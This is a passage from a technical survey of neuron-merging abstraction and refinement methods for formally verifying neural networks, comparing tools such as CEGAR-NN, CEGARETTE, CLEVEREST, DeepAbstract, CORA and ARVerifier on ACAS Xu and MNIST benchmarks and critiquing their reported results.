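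The threshold could also depend on the input. In the first example the solver could search for an $x$ with $\bar N(x) > 800 + 36x$, which is equivalent to the original query and still uses only one hidden neuron. This requires a linear function that stays below the difference of the two outputs, and a solver that accepts linear conditions involving both inputs and output.

Part of what is needed to compute such bounds already exists. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac et al., 2025) builds on an abstraction from the CORA toolbox that removes a group of neurons with similar ranges and adds their possible contribution to the next layer's bias as an interval. These intervals bound how far the smaller network can deviate from the original at each layer. The paper uses them to certify that the smaller network is an over-approximation, but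 not to tighten a property.

### CEGARETTE's results

Cohen and colleagues first compared three ways of computing $l$ and $u$ on the 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries. Interval bound propagation finished 397 queries. Symbolic bound tightening (SBT), which carries formulas in the inputs through the network instead of numbers, finished 851. DeepPoly, which keeps linear upper and lower bounds for every neuron, finished 833. They attribute DeepPoly finishing fewer queries than SBT to the fact that it needs more computation, and they used SBT for everything else.

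The main comparison was with CEGAR-NN. The last two columns count only queries that both tools solved.

| Network | Tool | Finished | Faster | Fewer refinements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | CEGAR-NN | 397 | 272 | 73 |
| | CEGARETTE | 851 | 115 | 2 |
| MNIST, 5 hidden layers | CEGAR-NN | 396 | 127 | 1 |
| | CEGARETTE | 576 | 252 | 283 |
| MNIST, 6 hidden layers | CEGAR-NN | 230 | 83 | 0 |
| | CEGARETTE | 718 | 134 | 133 |
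| MNIST, 15 hidden layers | CEGAR-NN | 595 | 195 | 6 |
| | CEGARETTE | 529 | 263 | 51 |

CEGARETTE finished 2,674 queries overall, 65% more than CEGAR-NN's 1,618. Its advantage is large on three of the four benchmarks, but on the deepest network it finished 66 fewer queries than CEGAR-NN. Cohen and colleagues attribute this shortfall to the solver, whose running time can change a lot after a small change to the input.

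The paper's other headline figure, a 586.25% improvement in refinement steps, needs a correction. It is the ratio of 469 to 80, whereas the paper's 12.85% figure for faster verification is a ratio minus one. Computed the same way, the improvement in refinement steps would be 486%. Either way, the figure reflects only how often one tool needed fewer refinements than the other, not how many refinements the tools performed.

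But on the ACAS Xu queries that both tools finished, CEGAR-NN was faster on 272 and CEGARETTE on 115. CEGAR-NN needed fewer refinements on 73 and CEGARETTE on 2. CEGARETTE's gain on ACAS Xu therefore comes entirely from the queries that CEGAR-NN could not finish, of which there are at least 454.

The MNIST counts have other discrepancies besides the wrong total for CEGAR-NN's timeouts. The text gives 653, 797 and 560 queries after filtering, but the table's rows add up to 664, 946 and 696. Both sets of numbers also exceed the 210 pairs that 30 images and seven values of $\delta$ can form. The researchers may have counted one query per competing digit, which would allow up to 1,890. These discrepancies don't change the overall comparison, where the gap is more than a thousand queries.

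### Do the results fit the derivation?

The results partly match the derivation. It implies that the choice of bound method should matter a lot, since a looser method gives $d = 0$ more often and leaves CEGAR-NN's loop unchanged. Interval bounds finished 397 ACAS Xu queries, the same number as CEGAR-NN, as we would expect if $d$ was zero throughout. Bounds also tend to loosen as they pass through more layers, so tightening should help least on a network with 15 hidden layers. That explains why there was no gain on that network, but not why there was a loss.

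The MNIST benchmark suits the method too. Random sampling before verification had already removed queries with easily found violations, and a good bound method may well prove robustness immediately at the smallest values of $\delta$.

Cohen and colleagues argue that the improvement on ACAS Xu must come from property tightening, because both tools use the same solver and merging code. If so, SBT bounds on the original networks should prove several hundred of those queries with no merging and no solver. They did not run this test. They also did not report how often $d$ was positive, how many answers were SAT or UNSAT, or how plain Marabou did on the same queries.

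That is harder to accept for ACAS Xu, because Zhao and colleagues ran the 900 robustness queries that come with CEGAR-NN and found that almost all of them are SAT, meaning the network does change its advice within the box. CEGARETTE's 20 robustness properties come from the same source. On a SAT query, $u$ must exceed $c$, so whenever $d$ is positive, every allowed input satisfies the tightened query and also the untightened one, whose threshold is lower. Tightening can then change which input the solver returns, but it cannot remove a spurious counterexample without leaving thousands of others.

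So either the two papers encoded the queries differently, or most of the ACAS Xu gain has another cause. One possible cause is the solver's configuration. SBT and DeepPoly were already part of Marabou, which uses methods of this kind in its own search. If selecting them for the output bounds also switched them on inside the solver, every solver call would have become faster, even without a higher threshold. This is a guess, but running CEGAR-NN with the same solver settings and $d$ fixed at zero would test it.

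### Letting an attack find the counterexamples

Zhao and colleagues instead start from the observation that a newly merged network is usually so coarse that it has violations almost everywhere. An adversarial attack can find one in a fraction of a second, without a complete solver.

The CLEVEREST tool uses projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point in the box, computes the gradient of a loss function that measures how close the output is to a violation, and moves each input coordinate a fixed distance in the direction that brings the violation closer. If a step leaves the box, the attack moves the point back to the edge. CLEVEREST takes ten steps, each a quarter of the box's width, from each of ten random starting points.

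The attack runs on the abstract network before every solver call:

1. If it finds a violation, the tool evaluates the original network on that input.
2. If the violation is real, the tool returns SAT. If it is spurious, the tool refines the network and attacks again.
3. Only when the attack fails does the tool call the solver. A spurious counterexample from the solver leads to another refinement and another attack.

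This remains sound, because the attack can only supply inputs, and the tool accepts UNSAT from the solver alone.

CLEVEREST also uses the attack to decide how far to merge at the start, whereas CEGAR-NN's indicator-guided merging uses fixed samples. CLEVEREST attacks the network again after every merge and adds the points the attack visited to its samples. When the merged network violates the property on any sample, CLEVEREST undoes the last merge and returns the previous network. Undoing that merge fixes the flaw in CEGAR-NN's stopping rule. For the claim $y \le 35$ on the three-neuron network, CLEVEREST would return the two-neuron network on which one solver call proves the claim.

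### What the attacks gained on the safety queries

Zhao and colleagues tested all four combinations of the two ideas on the 90 ACAS Xu safety queries, with a limit of three hours per query.

| Starting network | Attack before solver calls? | Solved, of 90 | Solver calls per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| merged to saturation | no (CEGAR-NN) | 41 | 2.24 |
| attack-guided merging | no | 55 | 2.49 |
| merged to saturation | yes | 61 | 1.09 |
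| attack-guided merging | yes (CLEVEREST) | 62 | 1.00 |

On the queries that both tools solved, CEGAR-NN took 3,584 seconds on average and the full version of CLEVEREST took 2,076. The attacks took 0.26 seconds on average, compared with about 1,007 seconds for CEGAR-NN's solver calls on abstract networks.

All 90 queries are UNSAT, so each needs at least one solver call, and CLEVEREST makes only one. Its remaining 28 failures must come from that call, which no attack can replace. This may also be why adding the attack to the saturated version halved the number of solver calls but made the shared queries only 1.09 times faster on average.

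The jump from 41 to 61 solved queries is worrying because wrong answers from Marabou explain it better than speed does. On 28 of the 90 queries, Marabou returned UNSAT for an abstract network that was SAT. Zhao and colleagues confirmed this by checking the abstract networks with another sound and complete tool. Some of the developers of Marabou and CEGAR-NN acknowledged the problem and said it arises when a network contains both very small and very large weights. Merging to saturation probably makes such a mix more likely, because a merged neuron's outgoing weight is the sum of the weights it replaces.

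In these 28 cases, CEGAR-NN's final answer was correct, since the property holds for the original network, but its proof was invalid, so Zhao and colleagues did not count them as solved. The 58 safety queries that Elboher and colleagues counted as solved in their original evaluation may also include correct answers with invalid proofs, since that evaluation used the same combination of saturation and Marabou.

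The attack protects against the error only by accident. If it finds a violation in the abstract network, the tool never runs the solver on that network, so the solver can't return a wrong answer for it. If the attack finds nothing, the tool would still accept a wrong UNSAT answer. Elboher, Isac and colleagues address this more directly by proposing to attach a checkable proof to each UNSAT answer.

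### What they gained on the robustness queries

CLEVEREST solved 877 of the 900 robustness queries. CEGAR-NN solved 860 when it used attack-guided merging but ran no attack before the solver calls. CLEVEREST was faster on every query that both solved, by a factor of 29.5 on average.

Almost all of these queries are SAT, and in most cases the attack found the violation without calling the solver. So another possible explanation for CEGAR-NN's median time of 0.026 seconds on them is that the solver was mostly finding real violations by chance in a very small network, and proving little.

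The factor of 29.5 depends on a weak baseline, at least if the code follows the printed algorithms. Attack-guided merging first attacks the original network. If it finds a violation, it discards the violation and returns the network with no merges. CLEVEREST then attacks this network again, finds a violation, confirms it and answers SAT. The baseline has no second attack, so it passes the unmerged network to Marabou, which has to find a violation itself.

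Merging plays no part in either case. For queries like these, attacking the original network once and stopping at the first violation would work as well. α,β-CROWN, which won the recent verification competitions, already runs an attack before its complete search, and Zhao and colleagues mention this as prior work. Their own contribution is using attacks inside the refinement loop, and the safety queries test that better.

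A third experiment used binary search, with a limit of six hours, to look for the largest $\delta$ at which a network stays robust. Each step is a verification query, so a faster tool completes more steps and gives a more precise answer. Over 20 such searches on one ACAS Xu network, CLEVEREST completed 3.35 steps on average, and CEGAR-NN with attack-guided merging completed 1.2. At one of the five input points, neither tool got past the first step.

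### Searching from the spurious counterexample

CLEVEREST attacks the abstract network and then checks the resulting input on the original. If the check fails, it uses the input only to guide refinement, even when a real violation is close by. For example, the claim $y \le 20$ on the three-neuron network has a spurious counterexample at $(0.5, 0)$ and a real one at $(1, 0)$. The original network's output rises with $x_1$ between these points, so a few more gradient steps on that network would reach the real counterexample.

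The verifier in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* uses this idea without merging any neurons. It relaxes the ReLUs into linear constraints, and when the resulting linear program has a spurious solution, it runs gradient descent from that solution to look for a real counterexample. A merging tool could do the same after each spurious counterexample, using a few evaluations of the original network.

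The choice of attack also matters. *Out of the Shadows* (2025), another verifier built on CORA, uses an attack that works with whole sets of inputs. This attack found violations in 60.3% more queries than FGSM, a standard attack that takes a single gradient step. CLEVEREST uses PGD with 100 steps per attack, which is stronger than FGSM, so the gain over PGD would presumably be smaller.

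## Can neurons be merged by similarity instead of by their effect on the output?

CEGAR-NN and its successors merge two neurons only if increasing either one moves the output in the same direction. To ensure this, these methods copy neurons and build the property being verified into the network as a single output. Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023), in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, object that the resulting abstract network is useful only for verifying that property. An abstract network that doesn't depend on the property could also help explain the original network's decisions.

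Neurons can also be merged when their values are similar. These values are rarely equal, so a sound method has to bound the difference between them and propagate that bound to the output.

### Clustering on sample inputs

*DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) runs a set of sample inputs through the network and records each neuron's values as a vector with one entry per sample. It then uses the k-means algorithm to divide each layer's vectors into $k$ clusters. In each cluster, it keeps the neuron nearest the centre as the representative, with its incoming weights unchanged. It deletes the other neurons and adds their outgoing weights to the representative's. For each layer, it uses binary search to look for the smallest $k$ that keeps the network's accuracy above a chosen level.

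If the neurons in a cluster have equal values on a sample, merging them doesn't change the output for that sample. Otherwise the error builds up from layer to layer. Let $\epsilon_i$ be the Euclidean distance between the vector of neuron $i$ and that of its representative, and let $err^{(\ell)}$ be the difference between the two networks' values in layer $\ell$. For ReLU networks, Ashok and colleagues prove that on every sample

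$$|err^{(\ell+1)}| \le |W^{(\ell)}\, err^{(\ell)}| + \epsilon^{(\ell+1)},$$

where $W^{(\ell)}$ holds the weights between the two layers. The first term is the error inherited from the previous layer, which ReLU cannot enlarge. The second comes from merging within the layer itself.

This bound loosens as the sample set grows, because the Euclidean distance accumulates over all samples. Two neurons that differ by 0.1 on each of 100 samples are a distance of 1 apart. The largest difference on any one sample, 0.1, would also be a valid bound.

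A more serious limitation is that the bound covers only the samples, while a verification query covers a whole region. To bridge this gap, Ashok and colleagues run DeepPoly on the abstract network and widen each representative's limits by $\epsilon$ before computing the next layer's limits. A small example (not from their paper) shows how this can produce a false proof. Let $0 \le x \le 1$ and

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

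with $x = 0.5$ as the only sample. Both neurons have the value 0.5 there, so they form a cluster with $\epsilon = 0$. The outgoing weight of the merged neuron is $1 - 1 = 0$, so the abstract network always returns 0 and the method concludes that $y$ never exceeds 0.5. But the original returns 1 at $x = 1$. Using the largest difference over the whole region, which is 1, would not help, because the method multiplies it by the merged weight of 0. A sound version would multiply it by the size of each deleted neuron's own outgoing weight.

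Ashok and colleagues tested DeepAbstract on MNIST networks, allowing accuracy to drop by at most 1%. On networks with six hidden layers, it removed 5.7% of the neurons when layers had 50 neurons each, and 61.7% when they had 1,000 each. DeepPoly timed out after an hour on the largest original network but took less than 21 minutes on the abstract version of that network. The verification result applies only to the smaller network, which would have to replace the original.

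Far fewer neurons could be merged when proofs had to be transferred back to the original network. On a network with six layers of 300 neurons, DeepPoly alone proved robustness for 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes. With 14.7% of the neurons removed, the whole procedure transferred proofs for 195 images in 36 minutes. With 19.4% removed, it transferred no proofs, although DeepPoly still verified 196 images on the abstract network. DeepAbstract has no refinement step, but Ashok and colleagues suggest restoring neurons where the transferred bounds become too loose.

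Chau and colleagues replace a neuron with a linear combination of several others instead of a single representative. For example, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(2x)$ may have very different values, but the second is always twice the first, so we can delete it without error by adding twice its outgoing weight to the first neuron's. They choose which neurons to keep with either a greedy search or a faster rule that keeps those whose values vary most across the samples. They also add a refinement procedure, and find that merging aggressively and then refining works better than merging moderately from the start. They prove an error bound but call it "still not very practical", and they offer the method as a component for verifiers, not as a verifier.

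### Weights that are ranges

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, obtain a guarantee for every input by turning each weight into an interval. The resulting network returns all the outputs that weights chosen from these intervals can produce. Sotoudeh and Thakur's abstract networks generalise this idea.

Suppose the neurons in a group $K$ merge into one, and those in a group $J$ in the next layer merge into another. The weight between the two merged neurons is the interval

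$$\Big[\,|K| \min_{k \in K,\, j \in J} w(k,j),\;\; |K| \max_{k \in K,\, j \in J} w(k,j)\Big],$$

and the bias ranges from the smallest to the largest bias in $J$. In their example, two pairs of neurons have the weights 7, 10, 8 and 11 between them. These span the interval from 7 to 11, and doubling it gives $[14, 22]$.

The factor $|K|$ is necessary because the merged neuron represents the average of its group. If $n$ neurons have nonnegative values, their total contribution to the next layer equals their average value times some number between $n$ times the smallest weight and $n$ times the largest. Negative inputs don't affect this argument because the method doesn't merge inputs.

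However, negative inputs do cause trouble when the solver runs. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal encode the interval network as a mixed integer linear program, which computes each neuron's lower limit from the lower ends of its incoming weight intervals and its upper limit from the upper ends. When an input is negative, the lower end of a weight interval gives the larger product, so the limits can be reversed. In $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, the merged neuron's incoming weight lies in $[-1, 1]$. At $x = -1$ the encoding requires the neuron's value to be at least 1 and at most 0, so the solver would rule out this input and could miss a violation there. Splitting the inputs into positive and negative parts, as for the max rule, avoids the problem.

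Interval networks don't need inc and dec classes, copies or a single output, but their upper bounds are often looser than the max rule's. Merging all three neurons of the earlier three-neuron network gives an incoming weight in $[1, 4]$ for $x_1$ and an outgoing weight in $[9, 15]$. At $(1, 0)$, the interval network's output ranges from 9 to 60. The max rule gives an upper bound of 48 there because it adds the outgoing weights 5, 3 and 4 to get 12, whereas the interval's upper end is three times the largest weight, or 15.

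Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal report results for one ACAS Xu network and say that several others behaved similarly. Gurobi didn't finish on the original network but did on the merged ones. They grouped the neurons at random, trying 30 groupings for each size. Even at the coarsest setting, the upper bound on the output varied by a factor of two between groupings. They propose no refinement step and leave the choice of groups to future work.

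### Moving the error into the bias

The CORA toolbox doesn't use samples. Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, first compute limits on each neuron's value that hold throughout the input box. They then collect neurons with similar limits into a "merge bucket" $B$, which contains every neuron whose limits lie within a given tolerance of some common value. The tool deletes these neurons and adds everything they could contribute to the biases of the next layer:

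$$\hat b(q) = b(q) + \sum_{v \in B} w(v,q)\,[\text{lb}(v), \text{ub}(v)].$$

The bucket only determines which neurons to delete, because each deleted neuron contributes its own interval. Ladner and Althoff describe the method as replacing the bucket with one constant neuron, but the constant cancels out of the formula. The method is sound because each deleted neuron's true value lies in its interval. It works for sigmoid and tanh as well as ReLU, and for any number of outputs.

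Replacing a neuron with an interval is a two-sided version of NARv's freezing, which fixes an inc neuron at its upper limit and a dec neuron at its lower limit. The interval contains both limits, so the neuron's class isn't needed. For a single-output query with the same limits, both methods allow the same maximum output, because the output is highest at the end of the interval that freezing uses. Intervals avoid the neuron copying that NARv requires, but the solver has to handle interval biases, whereas NARv produces an ordinary network that any solver accepts.

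CORA refines the network without using counterexamples. The user or tool starts with a small target for the fraction of neurons to keep, and a binary search finds the tolerance that achieves it. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, the tool raises the target and tries again, until it reaches the original network.

On three MNIST networks, Ladner and Althoff kept only 5% to 15% of the neurons and still verified all the test images, with pixel changes of up to 0.01. But for ReLU networks, most of the deleted neurons were inactive throughout the box. In one network with six layers of 200 neurons, reducing the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.0001 only changed the share of neurons kept from 31% to 29%. Deleting inactive neurons reduces the work in each computation but doesn't reduce the number of case splits.

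They also tested one ACAS Xu property, using a verifier that repeatedly splits the input box. The tool kept 61% of the neurons, and the average time fell from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds. It reduced the network only once, because limits that hold for the whole box also hold for every smaller box. A later interval-network method shrank ACAS Xu networks to 10 neurons, but Ladner and Althoff point out that its output ranges had radii of up to $10^{17}$, which makes them useless for proving the properties.

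### When is an error interval tighter than the max rule?

The following example is not from the papers. Let $0 \le x \le 1$ and

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x + 0.1), \quad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

The output never exceeds 2.1. The max rule merges the neurons into $2\,\text{ReLU}(x + 0.1)$, which reaches 2.2. The error-interval method deletes both neurons and allows any output from 0.1 to 2.1, so its upper bound is exact. With no other neurons in the network, its upper bound is always at least as tight as the max rule's, because the merged neuron's maximum output is at least as high as that of each neuron it replaces.

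The result can change if other neurons remain. Suppose we add a third neuron, so that $y = h_1 + h_2 + 2\,\text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. As $x$ grows, $h_1 + h_2$ rises as fast as the third term falls, so the output is always 2.1. The max rule keeps a neuron that increases with $x$, so the rise and fall still cancel. The error interval drops this dependence on $x$, so the solver can combine the highest value of $h_1 + h_2$, at $x = 1$, with the highest value of the third term, at $x = 0$.

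| Input range | Maximum of original | Max rule | Error interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 to 0.52 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.14 |

On a range of width $r$, the error interval gives $2.1 + 2r$, so it is tighter than the max rule if $r$ is below 0.05. In general, the error interval's error depends on how much the deleted neurons vary within the box, while the max rule's error depends on how far apart their incoming weights and biases are. Error intervals therefore suit narrow boxes and neurons that are almost constant, and the max rule suits neurons with nearly equal weights, even in a wide box.

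Combining the two would be exact here. We can keep $h_1$ and replace $h_2$ with $h_1$ plus an interval that contains the difference $h_2 - h_1$. The difference is always 0.1, so the network becomes $2h_1 + 0.1 + 2\,\text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which is 2.1 everywhere. This is clustering with a bound that holds for the whole region. The bound is easy to compute from the incoming weights, because ReLU never increases the difference between two sums.

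### Similarity as a guide to merging

Liu, Dong and colleagues use similarity only to decide which neurons to merge. Their tool, ARVerifier, makes inc and dec copies of each neuron as NARv does and merges them by the max and min rule. It picks the most similar pair of the same class, using three measures:

- **Interval similarity** is the length of the overlap between the two neurons' ranges, divided by the length of their union. DeepPoly computes the ranges.
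- **Value difference** measures how far apart the neurons' values are on a set of sample inputs.
- **Weight difference** adds up the differences between their incoming weights.

The combined score also includes a factor for depth, which favours merging in later layers because errors there pass through fewer layers before reaching the output.

In the three-neuron network with inputs between 0 and 1, the neurons range over $[0, 1]$, $[0, 4]$ and $[0, 2]$. With $(1, 0)$ as the sample, the measures are:

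| Pair | Interval similarity | Value difference | Weight difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1, v_3$ | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| $v_2, v_3$ | 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| $v_1, v_2$ | 1/4 | 3 | 4 |

ARVerifier would merge $v_1$ and $v_3$, the same pair that CEGAR-NN's indicator-guided merging picks.

Interval similarity can be misleading when the input box is narrow. For the neurons $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x + 0.1)$, interval similarity is 0.82 when $x$ ranges from 0 to 1, but 0 when $x$ ranges from 0.5 to 0.52, because the neurons' output ranges no longer overlap. Yet merging the neurons raises the output by the same amount in both cases. The other two measures can partly compensate. None of the three measures includes the outgoing weights, a limitation ARVerifier shares with the earlier tools.

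ARVerifier runs a PGD attack on the original network and uses the inputs the attack visits as samples, which tend to lie near the decision boundary. It stops merging when the abstract network violates the property on one of them. The paper does not mention undoing the last merge, so the first solver call may be wasted, as in CEGAR-NN.

Soundness depends only on the max and min rule. The ranges and samples affect which neurons ARVerifier merges, so a mistake in them could make the abstract network less precise but could not cause a false proof. Liu, Dong and colleagues state the guarantee for any input, so the problem with negative inputs in the first hidden layer remains.

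Refinement restores original neurons from the merged ones until the spurious counterexample no longer violates the property. To choose a neuron, the tool multiplies the change that restoring it would make to the incoming weights by the previous layer's values on the counterexample. It also uses the change in the outgoing weights, which CEGAR-NN's score omits, and favours earlier layers.

ARVerifier has no dependency graph, so it can restore any neuron. Liu, Dong and colleagues state that a refinement never raises the output for any input. The earlier two-layer example showed that this can be false unless the tool computes the merged weights in a fixed order, and the paper does not specify one.

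### What did ARVerifier gain?

Liu, Dong and colleagues ran ARVerifier with three solvers on the same 336 ACAS Xu and MNIST queries they used to test NARv, with the same 30-minute limit.

| Solver | Solved alone | Solved with ARVerifier | Total time alone | Total time with ARVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 316 | 323 | 39,399 s | 34,826 s |
| Verinet | 302 | 315 | 63,279 s | 51,445 s |
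| Marabou | 272 | 288 | 153,893 s | 135,125 s |

The total times, which evidently count each timeout as 1,800 seconds, fell by 11.6%, 18.7% and 12.2%. With Verinet, ARVerifier avoided 13 timeouts, or 23,400 seconds, about twice the total saving, so the gain comes entirely from queries that Verinet could not finish. ARVerifier slowed the faster solvers on easy queries. On ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN's average time rose from 7.9 to 9.5 seconds and Verinet's from 6.2 to 10.8, while the average for Marabou, the slowest of the three, fell from 147 to 126.

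The comparison with NARv and CEGAR-NN used Verinet for all three tools.

| | ARVerifier | NARv | CEGAR-NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries solved, of 336 | 315 | 306 | 301 |
| Total time | 51,445 s | 65,152 s | 96,826 s |
| Average time, ACAS Xu | 10.8 s | 9.8 s | 83.8 s |
| Solved, MNIST 4 layers, δ = 0.05 | 16 | 13 | 10 |
| Solved, MNIST 6 layers, δ = 0.05 | 15 | 12 | 10 |

NARv was slightly faster on ACAS Xu and on the two-layer MNIST network. ARVerifier's advantage came from the deeper networks, where it solved nine more queries than NARv.

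ARVerifier's headline improvements in running time, 26.64% over NARv and 46.87% over CEGAR-NN, are not comparable because the first is the time saved as a share of ARVerifier's time and the second is the time saved as a share of CEGAR-NN's. Measured the second way, ARVerifier took 21% less time than NARv. The paper's introduction also gives the two percentages for the wrong tools.

With $\delta = 0.02$, ARVerifier's first abstract networks had only about 3% fewer neurons than the originals, averaging 998 for the four-layer MNIST network and 1,484 for the six-layer one. The number of cases may have fallen by more, since copies of a neuron can share a state.

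Still, such a small reduction can hardly explain five extra queries out of 25 with Verinet on the six-layer network. The PGD attack may have found real counterexamples early, which can't be ruled out because the paper does not say how many queries were SAT. But early counterexamples can't easily explain the gains with α,β-CROWN, which runs its own attack first. Another possibility is that Verinet handles the single-output form of the query better. Running each solver on the preprocessed network without merging would show how much of the gain comes from merging.

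Liu, Dong and colleagues tested one part of the method separately, the choice of samples. On the four- and six-layer networks, verification was faster on most queries with samples from the PGD attack than with random samples.

### Proving that the smaller network covers the original

Verifying a smaller network means trusting two programs, one that builds the network and one that verifies it. The second can fail, as Marabou's wrong UNSAT answers on abstract networks showed. Elboher, Isac and colleagues propose that each program should produce a proof that an independent checker can test. Writing "unsat" for a query without a counterexample, they combine the two proofs with this rule:

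$$\frac{\text{unsat}\langle \bar N, P, Q\rangle \Rightarrow \text{unsat}\langle N, P, Q\rangle \qquad \text{unsat}\langle \bar N, P, Q\rangle}{\text{unsat}\langle N, P, Q\rangle}$$

The left-hand premise is that the abstract network covers the original, and the right-hand premise is that the abstract network satisfies the property. Because the two premises are proved independently, the rule can combine any verifier that produces proofs with any abstraction method that has its own proof rules.

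Marabou can already produce a proof of the property as a tree of case splits. This tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so Elboher, Isac and colleagues expect smaller networks to give smaller proofs. They apply the idea to CORA's abstraction, whose interval biases Marabou doesn't handle directly. One solution is to give Marabou two inequalities for each neuron, one for each end of the interval. Another is to add an extra input that can take any value in the interval.

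The proof that the abstract network covers the original goes layer by layer. It begins with a copy $\hat N_0$ of the original whose bias intervals have zero width, so it returns only the original's output. Each further step deletes neurons from one layer, and the set of possible outputs can only grow:

$$N(x) \in \hat N_0(x) \subseteq \hat N_1(x) \subseteq \dots \subseteq \bar N(x).$$

At each step, the checker compares the weights of the two networks and confirms that the new bias interval equals the deleted neurons' ranges multiplied by their outgoing weights. This takes no search, so the checker could use exact arithmetic.

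The paper's worked example deletes three neurons with ranges $[0, 0]$, $[0, 0]$ and $[0.09, 0.11]$ and outgoing weights 1, 1 and −5, which gives a bias interval of $[-0.55, -0.45]$. But the Marabou query uses $[-0.05, 0.45]$, which the paper gives as the range of the whole output. This makes the output at least 0.4 too high. Since the unwanted behaviour is a negative output, the error could hide a real violation. A checker that compared the query with the abstract network would catch it.

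The full procedure first runs an ordinary verifier without producing proofs. It generates the two proofs only after an UNSAT answer, and refines the abstract network if either proof fails.

CORA's abstraction and Marabou's proof production both exist as software, but Elboher, Isac and colleagues describe combining them as work in progress. They list implementing and evaluating the combination as next steps, so they have not yet measured proof size or checking time.

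Their proof rules do not cover merging by the max and min rule. A checker for such merges would not need any search either. It would confirm that every edge follows the sign rule for inc and dec neurons, and that the weights into each merged neuron are large enough for inc neurons or small enough for dec neurons. For merges in the first hidden layer, it would also apply the corner test for negative inputs.
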